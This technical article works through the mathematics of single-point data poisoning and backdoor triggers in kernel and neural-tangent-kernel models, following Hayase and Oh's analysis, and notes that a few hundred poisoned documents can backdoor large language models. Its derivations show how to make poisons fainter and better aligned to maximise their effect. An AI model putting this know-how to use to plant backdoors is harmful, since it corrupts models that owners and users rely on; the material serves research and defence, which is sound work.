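# How one poisoned training point changes predictions on unseen inputs: the linearised feature-space analysis

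## Poisoned training data and models with fixed features

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds doctored examples to the training set or alters existing ones, and does not need to modify the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

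*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates photographs of trucks from photographs of deer. An attacker overlays one truck photograph with vertical stripes so faint that a person has to look for them, and labels the result "deer". This mislabelled picture is the poison point (x_p, y_p), where x_p is the image and y_p is its label. The stripes are the trigger. If the attack works, the trained model still recognises ordinary trucks, but it outputs "deer" for a truck with the stripes added. Researchers call this hidden rule a backdoor. A test picture with the stripes is a triggered input, written x_a.

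Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) had already used such stripes in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. They added a faint sine wave to photographs of traffic signs but left every label correct, so that nobody inspecting the data would find a mislabelled picture. However, the attack required many striped images. In their tests on handwritten digits, it weakened rapidly once they striped less than a fifth of the target class. A wrong label makes the attack much easier, because when two images of a truck are nearly identical except for the stripes and have opposite labels, a model has to use the stripes to fit both.

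Attacks on language models use far more than one example, though the numbers can still be small. Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text and then trained it further on only clean data. The backdoor survived, and the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of triggered tests, by a generous measure that counted a test as a success if at least one of 32 samples contained the command.

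A single poison is the extreme case, and its mathematics is the simplest. Hayase and Oh, at the University of Washington, analysed it to explain a surprising result. They had written an algorithm that optimises poison images pixel by pixel, and the fewer poisons they allowed it, the fainter the stripes on each one became. Their analysis uses a much simpler model than the network they attacked. They say they published the work to show that a handful of poisoned examples can be enough, and so to prompt more work on defences.

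### Three goals

Some poisoning attackers want to ruin a model's overall accuracy. In NIST's example, attackers trained a spam filter on "spam" filled with words from legitimate mail, and it began to block real messages. Other attackers want to change the prediction on one chosen test input without affecting the rest. Backdoor attackers want to control the prediction on every input that carries a trigger, including inputs created after training. In the early demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a street-sign classifier mistook stop signs for speed limit signs whenever they carried a special sticker.

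The names for these goals vary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls them indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. NIST uses "availability" for the attack on overall accuracy, and Hayase and Oh at one point use "data poisoning" for that goal alone. The mathematics is the same for every goal, since it gives the change in the prediction at any test input, but the goal determines which inputs matter. A backdoor has to change the predictions on many images that contain the trigger, so it is harder to achieve with one example than a change to a single prediction.

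### Base points and perturbations

Both the poison point and the triggered input start life as clean pictures. Call those clean originals the base points, x̃_p and x̃_a. Then

x_p = x̃_p + Δ_p and x_a = x̃_a + Δ_a,

where Δ_p is the poison perturbation and Δ_a the test perturbation. (Hayase and Oh's printed definition subtracts the other way round, but the expansion they go on to use has the signs given here.) In the plain version of the attack both perturbations are the same stripes. Nothing requires that. The trigger fixes Δ_a, and the attacker remains free to choose Δ_p, so the practical question is which Δ_p does the most damage for a given trigger.

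Hayase and Oh assume that both perturbations are small and that both base points belong to the clean training set. The second assumption is natural for the poison, which the attacker can build from any available picture, but less natural for the triggered input, since the truck that someone adds stripes to at test time will usually not be in the training set.

### A linear model on fixed features

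The model in this analysis uses a feature map φ to turn an input x into a list of d numbers, φ(x). Its prediction is a weighted sum of those numbers, f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw. The map can be arbitrarily complicated. The features are called fixed because training adjusts only the weights w.

The kernel, K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), is the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors. It measures how strongly the two inputs are coupled. If it is zero, moving the weights along φ(x) to correct the prediction at x does not change the prediction at x′.

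Now write +1 for deer and −1 for truck, and take the sign of f(x) as the model's answer. Suppose there are n clean training inputs X with labels y, and stack their feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ. To fit every label exactly, the weights must satisfy Φw = y. With more features than examples, many different w will do, and minimum-norm regression picks the shortest. The shortest w can have no part perpendicular to all the training feature vectors, because such a part would add length without changing any training prediction. So w is a combination of those vectors, w = Φᵀα, and the condition becomes Kα = y, where K = ΦΦᵀ is now the n × n table of kernels between training inputs. Solving for α gives

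f(x) = yᵀK⁻¹k(X, x),

with k(X, x) the list of kernels between x and each training input. The inverse exists as long as no training feature vector is a combination of the others. (A ridge penalty, which punishes large weights, would relax the exact fit.)

Suppose each image has three features: how truck-like it is, how deer-like, and how striped. The training set holds one clean truck at (1, 0, 0), labelled −1, and one clean deer at (0, 1, 0), labelled 1. The shortest weight vector that fits both labels is (−1, 1, 0), so a striped truck at (1, 0, 0.5) gets −1, as a plain truck does. Any weight on stripes would fit the two labels, and it is zero only because that makes the vector shortest. Adding one striped truck mislabelled as a deer would make the stripe weight nonzero.

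### Why a wide network resembles this model

A neural network is not a linear model, and its weights θ enter the output f(x; θ) in a tangled way. For small movements away from the starting weights θ₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weight change. Its feature map is φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀), with one feature for each weight, equal to the rate at which the output moves when that weight moves. The output can still depend on the image itself in as curved a way as before. The kernel of these gradient features is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced.

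Squared loss, the sum of squared gaps between predictions and labels, makes the rest easy. Under gradient descent with small steps, the prediction at any input x changes at a rate proportional to

−Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training error changes the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel between x and that training input. If the kernel stays constant during training, the predictions follow a linear differential equation, which Jacot and colleagues solved, and the errors on the training set decay to zero. The trained network's prediction at x is yᵀK⁻¹k(X, x), the regression formula above, plus a remainder from the network's random output before training. Hayase and Oh omit this remainder, which is zero on the training inputs and averages to zero over random initialisations.

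This analysis assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, which is more nearly true of wider networks. A wide network's output sums contributions from so many units that each weight has to move only slightly to fit the labels, so the gradients hardly change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width the kernel does not change at all. In their simulations of a four-layer network, the kernel had grown visibly after 200 training steps at a width of 500 units, but stayed almost fixed at 10,000. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that the gap between a wide network and its linear expansion shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The linear approximation appeals to theorists because it turns a highly non-convex training problem into a convex one, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding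 of Neural Networks* (2024) explains.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour "lazy training", meaning that the model stays close to its linear expansion throughout training. Large width is one cause, but they showed that almost any smooth model also trains lazily if its output is multiplied by a large constant and its initial output is kept near zero. A tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the labels.

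Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear versions, including for a wide residual network, a standard image architecture. Chizat and colleagues found that common image networks perform worse when forced into the lazy regime, where features stay nearly fixed during training, and concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain their success. These findings are compatible because a network can be set up so that the linear model tracks it well, while networks tuned for accuracy may still get that accuracy from feature learning, in which the features change with the data.

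Hayase and Oh train the network to convergence on clean images and compute the gradients at the final weights rather than at the random initial weights. The resulting kernel is an empirical NTK, meaning one computed from a finite network at given weights. Holzmüller, Zaverkin and colleagues (2023) give a good reason for this choice in *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression*. Expanding around the trained weights approximates what would happen if training resumed with a few new examples added, so the features already reflect what the network learned from the clean data. The infinite-width theorems do not cover this use. The victim of the attack trains a network of ordinary width on clean and poisoned data together, and Hayase and Oh acknowledge that their kernel cannot reproduce that process exactly.

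### The floor and the height above it

In the example with three toy features, the span of the training features, here the clean truck and the clean deer, is a horizontal plane. The striped truck, at (1, 0, 0.5), lies half a unit above it. The projection P maps any point vertically onto this plane, and the residual projection, I − P, keeps only the point's height above the plane. For any number of examples and features, P = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φ.

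A poison can affect the model only through its height. A model retrained with the poison must still fit all the clean labels, so any change the poison makes to the weights must be perpendicular to the floor. A clean training input has zero height by construction, so if the base point is one of these, all of the poison's height comes from its perturbation. A truck photograph from outside the training set, by contrast, may already have some height before stripes are added.

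The feature space of a real network is very large. Hayase and Oh's image classifier has about ten million weights, and therefore about ten million features. They used the truck and deer classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, which together contain ten thousand training pictures. The feature vectors of those pictures span at most ten thousand of the ten million dimensions. This leaves many dimensions for a poisoned picture to use, but the count alone does not determine how far a faint stripe moves a picture's feature vector outside that span.

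Nobody has to handle the ten million features directly, because kernels are enough:

φ(x)ᵀ(I − P)φ(x′) = K(x, x′) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x′).

Holzmüller and colleagues use the same expression, with an added term for noisy labels, to decide which inputs are worth paying someone to label. In their setting, the expression is the covariance between the predictions at x and x′ that remains once the training labels are known. When x′ = x, it is both the squared height of x and the remaining uncertainty about the prediction there. The existing labels do little to settle the prediction at an input high above the floor, which is useful for both an honest labeller and a poisoner to know.

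### Two meanings of "transfer"

The clean model's prediction for a faintly striped truck is close to −1, so a poison with the label "deer" contradicts it. The poison's label error is the gap between its label and that prediction. The transfer ratio, A, is the fraction of this error that training passes on to the same model's prediction for a test input.

The security literature mostly uses "transfer" in a different sense. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), an attack developed against one model, the surrogate, transfers if it also works against another. Attackers rely on this when they cannot see the target model.

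Hayase and Oh's work involves two kinds of transfer. They design poisons against the kernel model, where the effect has to carry over from the poison to the trucks with the trigger. They then put the same poisons into the training set of an actual network, where the attack has to carry over from one model to another. A poison may flip the prediction for every striped truck in the kernel regression but have very little effect when a real network trains on it.

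## The exact change in a prediction when one training point is added

Suppose someone trains the kernel model on the clean data, then adds the poison point (x_p, y_p) and trains it again. Equation 4 of Hayase and Oh's paper gives the difference between the two models' predictions at any test input x_a:

f⁺(x_a) − f(x_a) = [s(x_p, x_a) / s(x_p, x_p)] × (y_p − f(x_p)).

Here f is the clean model, f⁺ is the poisoned model, and s(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀ(I − P)φ(x′) is the kernel after the residual projection. The fraction is the transfer ratio A, and the last bracket is the label error. The formula is exact for a linear model on fixed features. Only the later Taylor expansion assumes that the stripes are faint and that the base point comes from the training set.

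### Derivation

Hayase and Oh remark that the formula follows from the Schur complement and leave out the steps, so what follows is a reconstruction.

The clean model's prediction is f(x) = αᵀk(X, x), where the coefficients α solve Kα = y. Adding the poison gives the kernel table one more row and one more column. Write b = k(X, x_p) for the kernels between the poison and the clean inputs, and c = K(x_p, x_p) for the new corner entry. The poisoned model has new coefficients α⁺ on the clean inputs and one extra coefficient, β, on the poison. To fit every label they must satisfy

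Kα⁺ + bβ = y,

bᵀα⁺ + cβ = y_p.

The first line gives α⁺ = α − K⁻¹bβ. Substituting this into the second line gives

bᵀα + (c − bᵀK⁻¹b)β = y_p.

The first term is the clean model's prediction at the poison, f(x_p). The bracket is s(x_p, x_p), by the kernel expression for the residual projection. Mathematicians call it the Schur complement of K in the larger table: the part of the corner entry that survives once the other rows have been eliminated. Therefore

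β = (y_p − f(x_p)) / s(x_p, x_p).

It remains to compute the new prediction at x_a, which is

f⁺(x_a) = k(X, x_a)ᵀα⁺ + K(x_p, x_a)β = f(x_a) + [K(x_p, x_a) − bᵀK⁻¹k(X, x_a)]β.

The square bracket is s(x_p, x_a), and equation 4 follows.

One can also invert the enlarged table directly. With v = K⁻¹b and s short for s(x_p, x_p), the inverse has K⁻¹ + vvᵀ/s in the upper left, −v/s along the new row and column, and 1/s in the corner. Multiplying this inverse by the labels gives the same α⁺ and β. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) works through this version step by step for a model with a ridge penalty.

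The derivation divides by s(x_p, x_p), so it fails when the poison's feature vector lies in the span of the training feature vectors, where s(x_p, x_p) is zero. An exact copy of a training image of a truck, relabelled "deer", is one such case, and no weights can fit both labels because the two images have the same feature vector.

### Label error, coupling and self-coupling

The floor and the height above it offer a quicker way to the same result, which Hayase and Oh do not use. Since retraining can move the weights only perpendicular to the floor, the shortest move that also fits the poison runs along the poison's own residual features:

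w⁺ − w = (I − P)φ(x_p) × (y_p − f(x_p)) / s(x_p, x_p).

Taking the inner product with φ(x_a) gives equation 4 again.

The label error is the change that retraining must make to the prediction at the poison. The coupling, s(x_p, x_a), is how much the prediction at x_a shifts when the weights move one step along the poison's residual features. If it is negative, a poison labelled "deer" pushes the test input further towards "truck". The self-coupling, s(x_p, x_p), is the shift that the same step produces at the poison itself, and it equals the poison's squared height. When the self-coupling is small, each step changes the prediction at the poison only slightly, so the weights have to move far before that prediction reaches y_p. This movement also shifts the prediction at every other input coupled to the poison.

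At a clean training input the coupling is zero, so the prediction does not change. The ratio is 1 at the poison itself and at any test input whose features are identical to the poison's, as in a feature-collision attack.

In a small example, each picture has two features, how truck-like it is and how striped it is. The training set holds one clean truck with features (1, 0) and label −1, so the clean weights are (−1, 0). The poison has features (1, 0.5) and label 1, and the test input is a more heavily striped truck with features (1, 1). The clean model predicts −1 for both the poison and the test input.

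The features of the existing training points span the horizontal axis, so the residual projection keeps only the second feature. This feature is 0.5 at the added point and 1 at the test input, which gives a self-coupling of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a coupling of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The ratio of coupling to self-coupling is 2, and the label error at the added point is 1 − (−1) = 2. Their product is 4, so the prediction at the test input rises from −1 to 3.

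Solving for the weights confirms this. Fitting the clean truck requires w₁ = −1, and fitting the poison requires w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 4. At (1, 1) the model outputs −1 + 4 = 3. This exceeds the attacker's label by 2 because the test input has twice as much stripe as the poison.

The weight change is perpendicular to the old weights, so the squared length of w grows by exactly (y_p − f(x_p))² / s(x_p, x_p). For a given error y_p − f(x_p), the growth is larger when s(x_p, x_p) is smaller. In the example, the squared length grows by 4/0.25 = 16, from 1 to 17. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, measured this kind of growth on real images. They fitted a kernel model to pairs of classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, then sorted the training images into ten groups, from those that most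 harmed test predictions to those that most helped. The two extreme groups added most to the length of the weight vector.

### What the label contributes

For a fixed poison picture, the prediction at x_a changes linearly with the poison's label y_p, with slope A. In the example, labelling the poison 0 instead of 1 gives a stripe weight of 2 and a test prediction of 1. With the label −1, the stripe weight is zero and the prediction stays at −1.

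In general, if the clean model already predicts the added point's label, adding the point doesn't change the prediction at any input, however unusual the added image is. The clean weights already fit the enlarged training set, and they are still the shortest weight vector that does.

This explains why a wrong label helps the attacker so much. A faintly striped truck labelled "deer" has a label error of about 2, while a correctly labelled, striped copy of a training deer has almost none unless the stripes alone have already moved the clean prediction. This is roughly consistent with Barni and colleagues needing many striped images for their correctly labelled attack, but they added stripes to existing training images, whereas the formula describes adding a new one.

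A classifier's labels also limit the attacker. They can only be −1 or +1, so the label error can't go much above 2, and any further gain has to come from a larger ratio. If the clean predictions at the poison and the test input are both −1, a ratio of 0.5 brings the test prediction to zero, and a larger ratio flips its sign.

The clean labels enter only through the clean predictions f(x_p) and f(x_a). The ratio A depends only on the inputs, so someone who knew every training picture but none of the labels could compute it for any candidate poison and any test input.

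In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) study this sensitivity to labels for models in general. Their target-response Jacobian is a table of how much each prediction changes when one training label changes by one unit. For kernel regression, predictions change exactly linearly with the labels, and the poison's entry in the table, computed on the poisoned model, is A.

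For other models, linearity is only a local approximation, but it was a good one in their tests. They changed labels at random, refitted small networks with one hidden layer, and compared the actual shifts in prediction with the predicted ones. On three tabular datasets, the largest with a million examples, the predicted shifts accounted for at least 99% of the variation at a typical test point. For a digit classifier, the figure was 92%. In the classification tests, they moved labels by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each refit started from the trained weights. Complete relabelling and training from scratch are harder cases, and both may well occur in a poisoning attack.

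### The Gaussian-process reading

Equation 4 also appears in the statistics of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances given by a kernel. If the weights w are independent standard Gaussians, then g(x) = φ(x)ᵀw is a Gaussian process with kernel K(x, x′).

Now suppose the clean labels arrive. Knowing that Φw = y fixes the part of w that lies in the floor, and fixes it at the minimum-norm solution. The perpendicular part, (I − P)w, is independent of the part in the floor, because the weights' distribution is the same in every direction. The labels therefore carry no information about it, and it keeps its mean of zero and its covariance of I − P. So the average prediction at x is f(x), and the covariance that remains between g(x) and g(x′) is

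φ(x)ᵀ(I − P)φ(x′) = s(x, x′).

This is the posterior covariance, which Holzmüller and colleagues used to choose inputs to label. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves the identity for kernels in general, including those with infinitely many features. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) calls s the residual kernel.

Suppose we add one observation, g(x_p) = y_p. The standard rule for Gaussian variables adds a correction to the old estimate at x_a. The correction is the surprise at x_p (y_p minus the old estimate there), multiplied by the covariance between the two values and divided by the variance at x_p. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) explains the rule in similar words for a first observation. With s as the covariance and the label error as the surprise, the rule is equation 4. It does not distinguish a true but unexpected label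 from a planted one.

The transfer ratio is the regression slope for predicting g(x_a) from g(x_p). It equals their correlation times the standard deviation of g(x_a) divided by that of g(x_p). In the example, the posterior standard deviations are 0.5 at the poison and 1 at the test input, and the correlation is 1. The ratio is therefore 2, so an error of 2 at the poison implies a correction of 4 at the test input. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ratio can exceed 1 only if the clean data leave the test prediction more uncertain than the prediction at the poison.

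It also suggests where low self-coupling occurs. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* gives bounds showing that, for certain smooth kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the posterior variance at x falls towards zero as training inputs fill the gaps around x. The NTK is not of this type, so the bounds do not carry over directly, but the geometry is similar in that a poison close to clean training data tends to have little height.

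Other fields use the update to predict the effect of a data point before collecting or labelling it. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses it to calculate how the next measurement would shift an estimate. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels*, do the same for neural networks to choose which unlabelled picture to label. They compute an empirical NTK at the trained weights and treat each candidate, with a guessed label, as an added training point. Their formula has an extra term for clean labels that the network has not fitted exactly, and without that term it reduces to equation 4.

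The method inverts the kernel matrix of the existing data once, and then needs only some matrix multiplication for each candidate point. This took less than a hundredth of the time that retraining for every candidate would have taken. An attacker could screen candidate poisons just as quickly.

### Why influence functions give a different answer

The best-known tool for tracing a prediction back to a training example is the influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Koh and Liang compute the rate at which the fitted parameters change when the weight of one training example increases by an infinitesimal amount. This rate is −H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. They then extrapolate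 linearly from this rate to estimate the effect of a whole example.

Their theory requires a strictly convex loss, which minimum-norm regression lacks when features outnumber examples. A comparison therefore needs a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of w, added to the sum of squared errors. The derivation of equation 4 goes through as before with λ added to the diagonal of the kernel table, and *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* gives the result:

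exact change = [s(x_p, x_a) / (s(x_p, x_p) + λ)] × (y_p − f(x_p)).

Here f is the clean ridge model, and s contains (K + λI)⁻¹ instead of K⁻¹. For a Gaussian process, λ is the variance of the label noise.

The influence estimate for the same added point is a fresh calculation. Apart from a common factor of 2, H is ΦᵀΦ + λI and the poison's gradient is −(y_p − f(x_p))φ(x_p). The estimated change at x_a is therefore φ(x_a)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x_p) times the label error. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* proves that λφ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x) = s(x, x), and the same algebra works for two different inputs. Hence

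influence estimate = [s(x_p, x_a) / λ] × (y_p − f(x_p)).

This estimate leaves the self-coupling out of the denominator, so it is too large by a factor of 1 + s(x_p, x_p)/λ. With a self-coupling of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.01, the factor is 26.

The overstatement is slightly worse for the striped trucks, because the penalty raises the self-coupling to about 0.26. Refitting with λ = 0.01 moves the test prediction by 3.8, whereas the influence estimate is 101.

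The error in influence functions comes from extrapolating linearly from a poison weight of 0 to a weight of 1. If the poison has a weight ε between 0 and 1 in the training loss, the exact change in the prediction is εs(x_p, x_a) / (εs(x_p, x_p) + λ) times the label error. This change rises steeply at first and soon flattens, because the remaining label error shrinks as the model begins to fit the poison. With the round figures s(x_p, x_p) = 0.25 and λ = 0.01, the poison reaches half of its greatest possible effect at ε = 0.04, or 4% of the weight of an ordinary example.

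When a point is removed from a trained model, the error in the influence estimate reverses. The poisoned model already fits the poison closely, so the remaining residual is small and the estimate is too low by the same factor. Regression textbooks express this through the point's leverage, h, which measures how much its label determines its own fitted value. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives h = t/(1 + t) for ridge regression, where t is here s(x_p, x_p)/λ, so the correction 1/(1 − h) is again 1 + s(x_p, x_p)/λ. Geertsema and Geertsema show that influence equals label sensitivity times the training residual. The estimate is therefore useless for a poison that the model fits exactly, because it is zero even if the poison has changed the prediction for every striped truck.

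Experiments support the algebra. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, added mislabelled pictures, such as an automobile labelled "truck", to the training set of a logistic regression on fixed image features. They estimated how removing each picture would change the model's prediction for it. Ordinary influence functions underestimated the change, while a version multiplied by 1/(1 − h) came close to the actual value. Zhang and Zhang proved, for kernel regression with the NTK, that the relative error of the influence estimate approaches at least 100% as the penalty goes to zero, apart from a term they argue is usually small. Their exact kernel formula for removal was much more accurate. Its predictions for the 40 most influential images correlated at 0.97 or above with the results of retraining two-layer networks 10,000 to 80,000 units wide.

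Koh and Liang, by contrast, found that influence estimates closely matched retraining when they removed single images from the training set of a logistic regression on MNIST. With 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each, one image has very little leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins likewise found influence functions accurate when examples far outnumbered features, or under strong regularisation. A single poisoned point in a model with millions of features and little regularisation is close to the worst case for the accuracy of these estimates.

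For a given poison, influence functions overstate the change by the same factor at every test input, so they still correctly rank which predictions will move most. But an attacker who uses them to choose between poisons can pick the wrong one. In the two-feature example, influence functions predict a larger change from a poison at (1, 1) than from a less heavily striped one at (1, 0.5), because its coupling to the test input is twice as large. With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, the exact formula gives the larger change for the poison at (1, 0.5), because halving the stripes halves the coupling but cuts the self-coupling to a quarter.

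## The first-order approximation and the alignment condition

The exact formula gives the transfer ratio for any candidate poison, but it does not show why a fainter poison should have a larger ratio. Hayase and Oh explain this with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the feature map as linear near a clean picture.

### The expansion

For the poison, the expansion is

φ(x_p) ≈ φ(x̃_p) + Dφ(x̃_p)Δ_p.

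Dφ is the Jacobian of the feature map, the matrix of its first derivatives. It has a row for each feature and a column for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that pixel value. If the stripes Δ_p are faint, multiplying the Jacobian by Δ_p gives the change they cause in every feature. The feature map at the triggered input can be expanded in the same way around the base point x̃_a, with the trigger Δ_a in place of Δ_p.

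Both base points are clean training pictures, so their feature vectors lie in the floor and the residual projection sends them to zero: (I − P)φ(x̃_p) = (I − P)φ(x̃_a) = 0. Only the projected perturbations remain,

u_p = (I − P)Dφ(x̃_p)Δ_p and u_a = (I − P)Dφ(x̃_a)Δ_a.

The coupling s(x_p, x_a) is therefore close to the inner product ⟨u_p, u_a⟩, and the self-coupling s(x_p, x_p) is close to the squared length ‖u_p‖². This gives

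A ≈ ⟨u_p, u_a⟩ / ‖u_p‖².

Hayase and Oh's printed definition of the perturbations has the signs reversed, but this does not change A, because the two minus signs cancel in the numerator and the denominator is a square.

It helps to separate the direction of u_p from its length. The projected alignment, a = ⟨u_p, u_a⟩/‖u_p‖, is the component of u_a along the direction of u_p, and

A ≈ a / ‖u_p‖.

The alignment can't exceed ‖u_a‖, and equals it only when u_p and u_a point in the same direction. The same stripes on two different trucks usually give different directions, because the Jacobian varies from picture to picture.

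Suppose the attacker halves the contrast of the poison's stripes. This halves u_p without changing its direction, so a stays the same and A doubles. Fitting the poison's label then takes twice the weight on stripes, so the prediction on the unchanged striped test truck shifts twice as far. If the poison and the triggered input come from the same truck and the poison's stripes have a tenth of the trigger's contrast, A is 10.

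An attacker can also shorten u_p by removing the part of it that does not point along u_a. Suppose u_a = (1, 0) and u_p = (0.5, 0.5). Their inner product and the squared length of u_p are both 0.5, so A = 1. Removing the second component of u_p leaves the inner product unchanged but reduces the squared length to 0.25, so A rises to 2. The attacker therefore has reason to adjust the pattern of the stripes as well as their contrast.

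Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar scaling in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They analysed linear classifiers with a ridge penalty, trained on Gaussian data in which an attacker has relabelled a fixed fraction of the examples and added a trigger of strength α to each of those. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, training with squared loss gives the model an average weight along the trigger proportional to α/(B + Cα²), where B and C are positive and do not depend on α. For large α this is close to 1/(Cα), so halving α roughly doubles the weight. Their features are the inputs themselves, so the result does not depend on a Taylor expansion. The constant B, which has no counterpart in the formula for A, stops the growth when α is small.

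### How large A has to be

With a label error of 2 and a clean prediction of −1 for the striped test truck, the poisoned model predicts

−1 + 2A.

A ratio of 1 moves the prediction all the way to the attacker's label. Hayase and Oh give this as their example of a successful attack, but the prediction changes sign at any ratio above 1/2.

Suppose success requires A to be at least 1/c for some positive c. Substituting a/‖u_p‖ for A and rearranging gives

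‖u_p‖ ≤ c × a.

This is equation 5 of the paper for a single test input. The published version has the smallest alignment over all the target inputs on the right-hand side, and specifies c only as a positive constant. The two thresholds give c = 1 for the full label and c = 2 for a change of sign. For a change of sign the inequality has to be strict, since equality leaves the prediction at exactly zero.

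These values assume clean predictions of −1, and other predictions change them. For a change of sign, the general value is

c = (1 − f(x_p)) / (−f(x_a)),

provided f(x_a) is negative. If the stripes alone have already moved the clean prediction for the test truck from −1 to −0.5, then c is 4, and a poison twice as long will do. The prediction at the poison approaches −1 as its stripes fade. The prediction at the test truck does not, because the trigger keeps its full strength whatever the attacker does to the poison.

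### Three striped trucks

Consider three test trucks for which u_a has length 1. Their alignments with the poison are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The attacker tries three versions of the poison, which differ only in the contrast of their stripes. Each cell gives the ratio A, followed by the poisoned model's prediction:

| Length of u_p | a = 0.9 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.1 → −0.8 |
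| 0.5 | 1.8 → 2.6 | 1 → 1 | 0.2 → −0.6 |
| 0.15 | 6 → 11 | 3.33 → 5.67 | 0.67 → 0.33 |

With a poison of length 1, only the best-aligned truck is classified as a deer, and the next one is exactly on the decision boundary. Halving the length flips the second truck too. The poorly aligned truck flips only when the length falls below 0.2, and it reaches the full deer label at 0.1.

By then the prediction for the best-aligned truck is far beyond the target. This does not matter to an attacker who cares only about signs, but Hayase and Oh optimise their poisons by minimising half the squared gap between the prediction and the attacker's label. A prediction of 11 gives a loss of 50, whereas an unpoisoned prediction of −1 gives a loss of 2. For a single test input, the loss is lowest when ‖u_p‖ = a, which makes A exactly 1. The loss therefore penalises fading the stripes too far, which equation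 5 does not.

For a fourth truck with an alignment of −0.1, the three poisons change the prediction to −1.2, −1.4 and −2.33, so fading the stripes only moves it further toward "truck". No size of poison works, because ‖u_p‖ is positive and c × a is negative. The attacker has to change the direction of u_p. Inverting the stripes, so that dark bands become light ones, would reverse u_p and change the alignment to 0.1, but it would also make the alignments of the other three trucks negative. A truck with an alignment of zero keeps its old prediction whatever the size of the poison.

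### Higher-order terms

The alignment condition depends on six premises:

- The features stay fixed while the model trains.
- The model fits every label exactly.
- Both base points belong to the clean training set.
- The clean model predicts about −1 for both the poison and the triggered input.
- The feature map has a Jacobian at both base points.
- Both perturbations are small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible.

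The Taylor expansion itself needs only the Jacobian and the small perturbations.

Suppose first that the feature map is smooth, and let r_p be the part of φ(x_p) that the linear term misses. If the second derivatives are bounded, r_p shrinks at least as fast as the square of the perturbation, so halving the contrast of the stripes halves u_p but cuts the bound on r_p to a quarter. The approximation at the poison therefore improves as the poison gets fainter. This fails if the stripes move the features only within the floor, because u_p is then zero and only the higher-order terms remain. The approximation has to be most accurate for poorly aligned test inputs. For example, if u_a has length 1 and the alignment is 0.1, a remainder one tenth as long as u_p could cancel the coupling completely.

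The triggered input also has a remainder, r_a, which fading the poison does not change. The component of r_a along u_p adds directly to the alignment. If the linear term contributes 0.1 and the remainder contributes −0.15, the true alignment is −0.05, and fading the poison pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

Fortunately, nothing requires a linear approximation at x_a. Equation 4 contains the feature vector φ(x_a) itself, so one can keep its exact projection, h_a = (I − P)φ(x_a), and write

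A ≈ ⟨u_p, h_a⟩ / ‖u_p‖².

The alignment is now the component of h_a along u_p, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The trigger can be arbitrarily large, and x_a no longer needs a base point in the training set. Kernels are again enough to compute the alignment, since ⟨u_p, h_a⟩ is the rate at which s(x, x_a) changes as x moves away from x̃_p along the stripes.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. The single clean training input is at 0, the poison is at ε, the triggered input is at 1, and the kernel is the Gaussian K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Here ‖u_p‖ = ε and ‖u_a‖ = 1, so the fully linear formula gives A = 1/ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.1 and 100 for ε = 0.01. The exact ratios are 6.38 and 61.0, and the formula stays about 60% too high however small ε becomes. The version with h_a gives 6.07 and 60.7, both about 0.3 too low.

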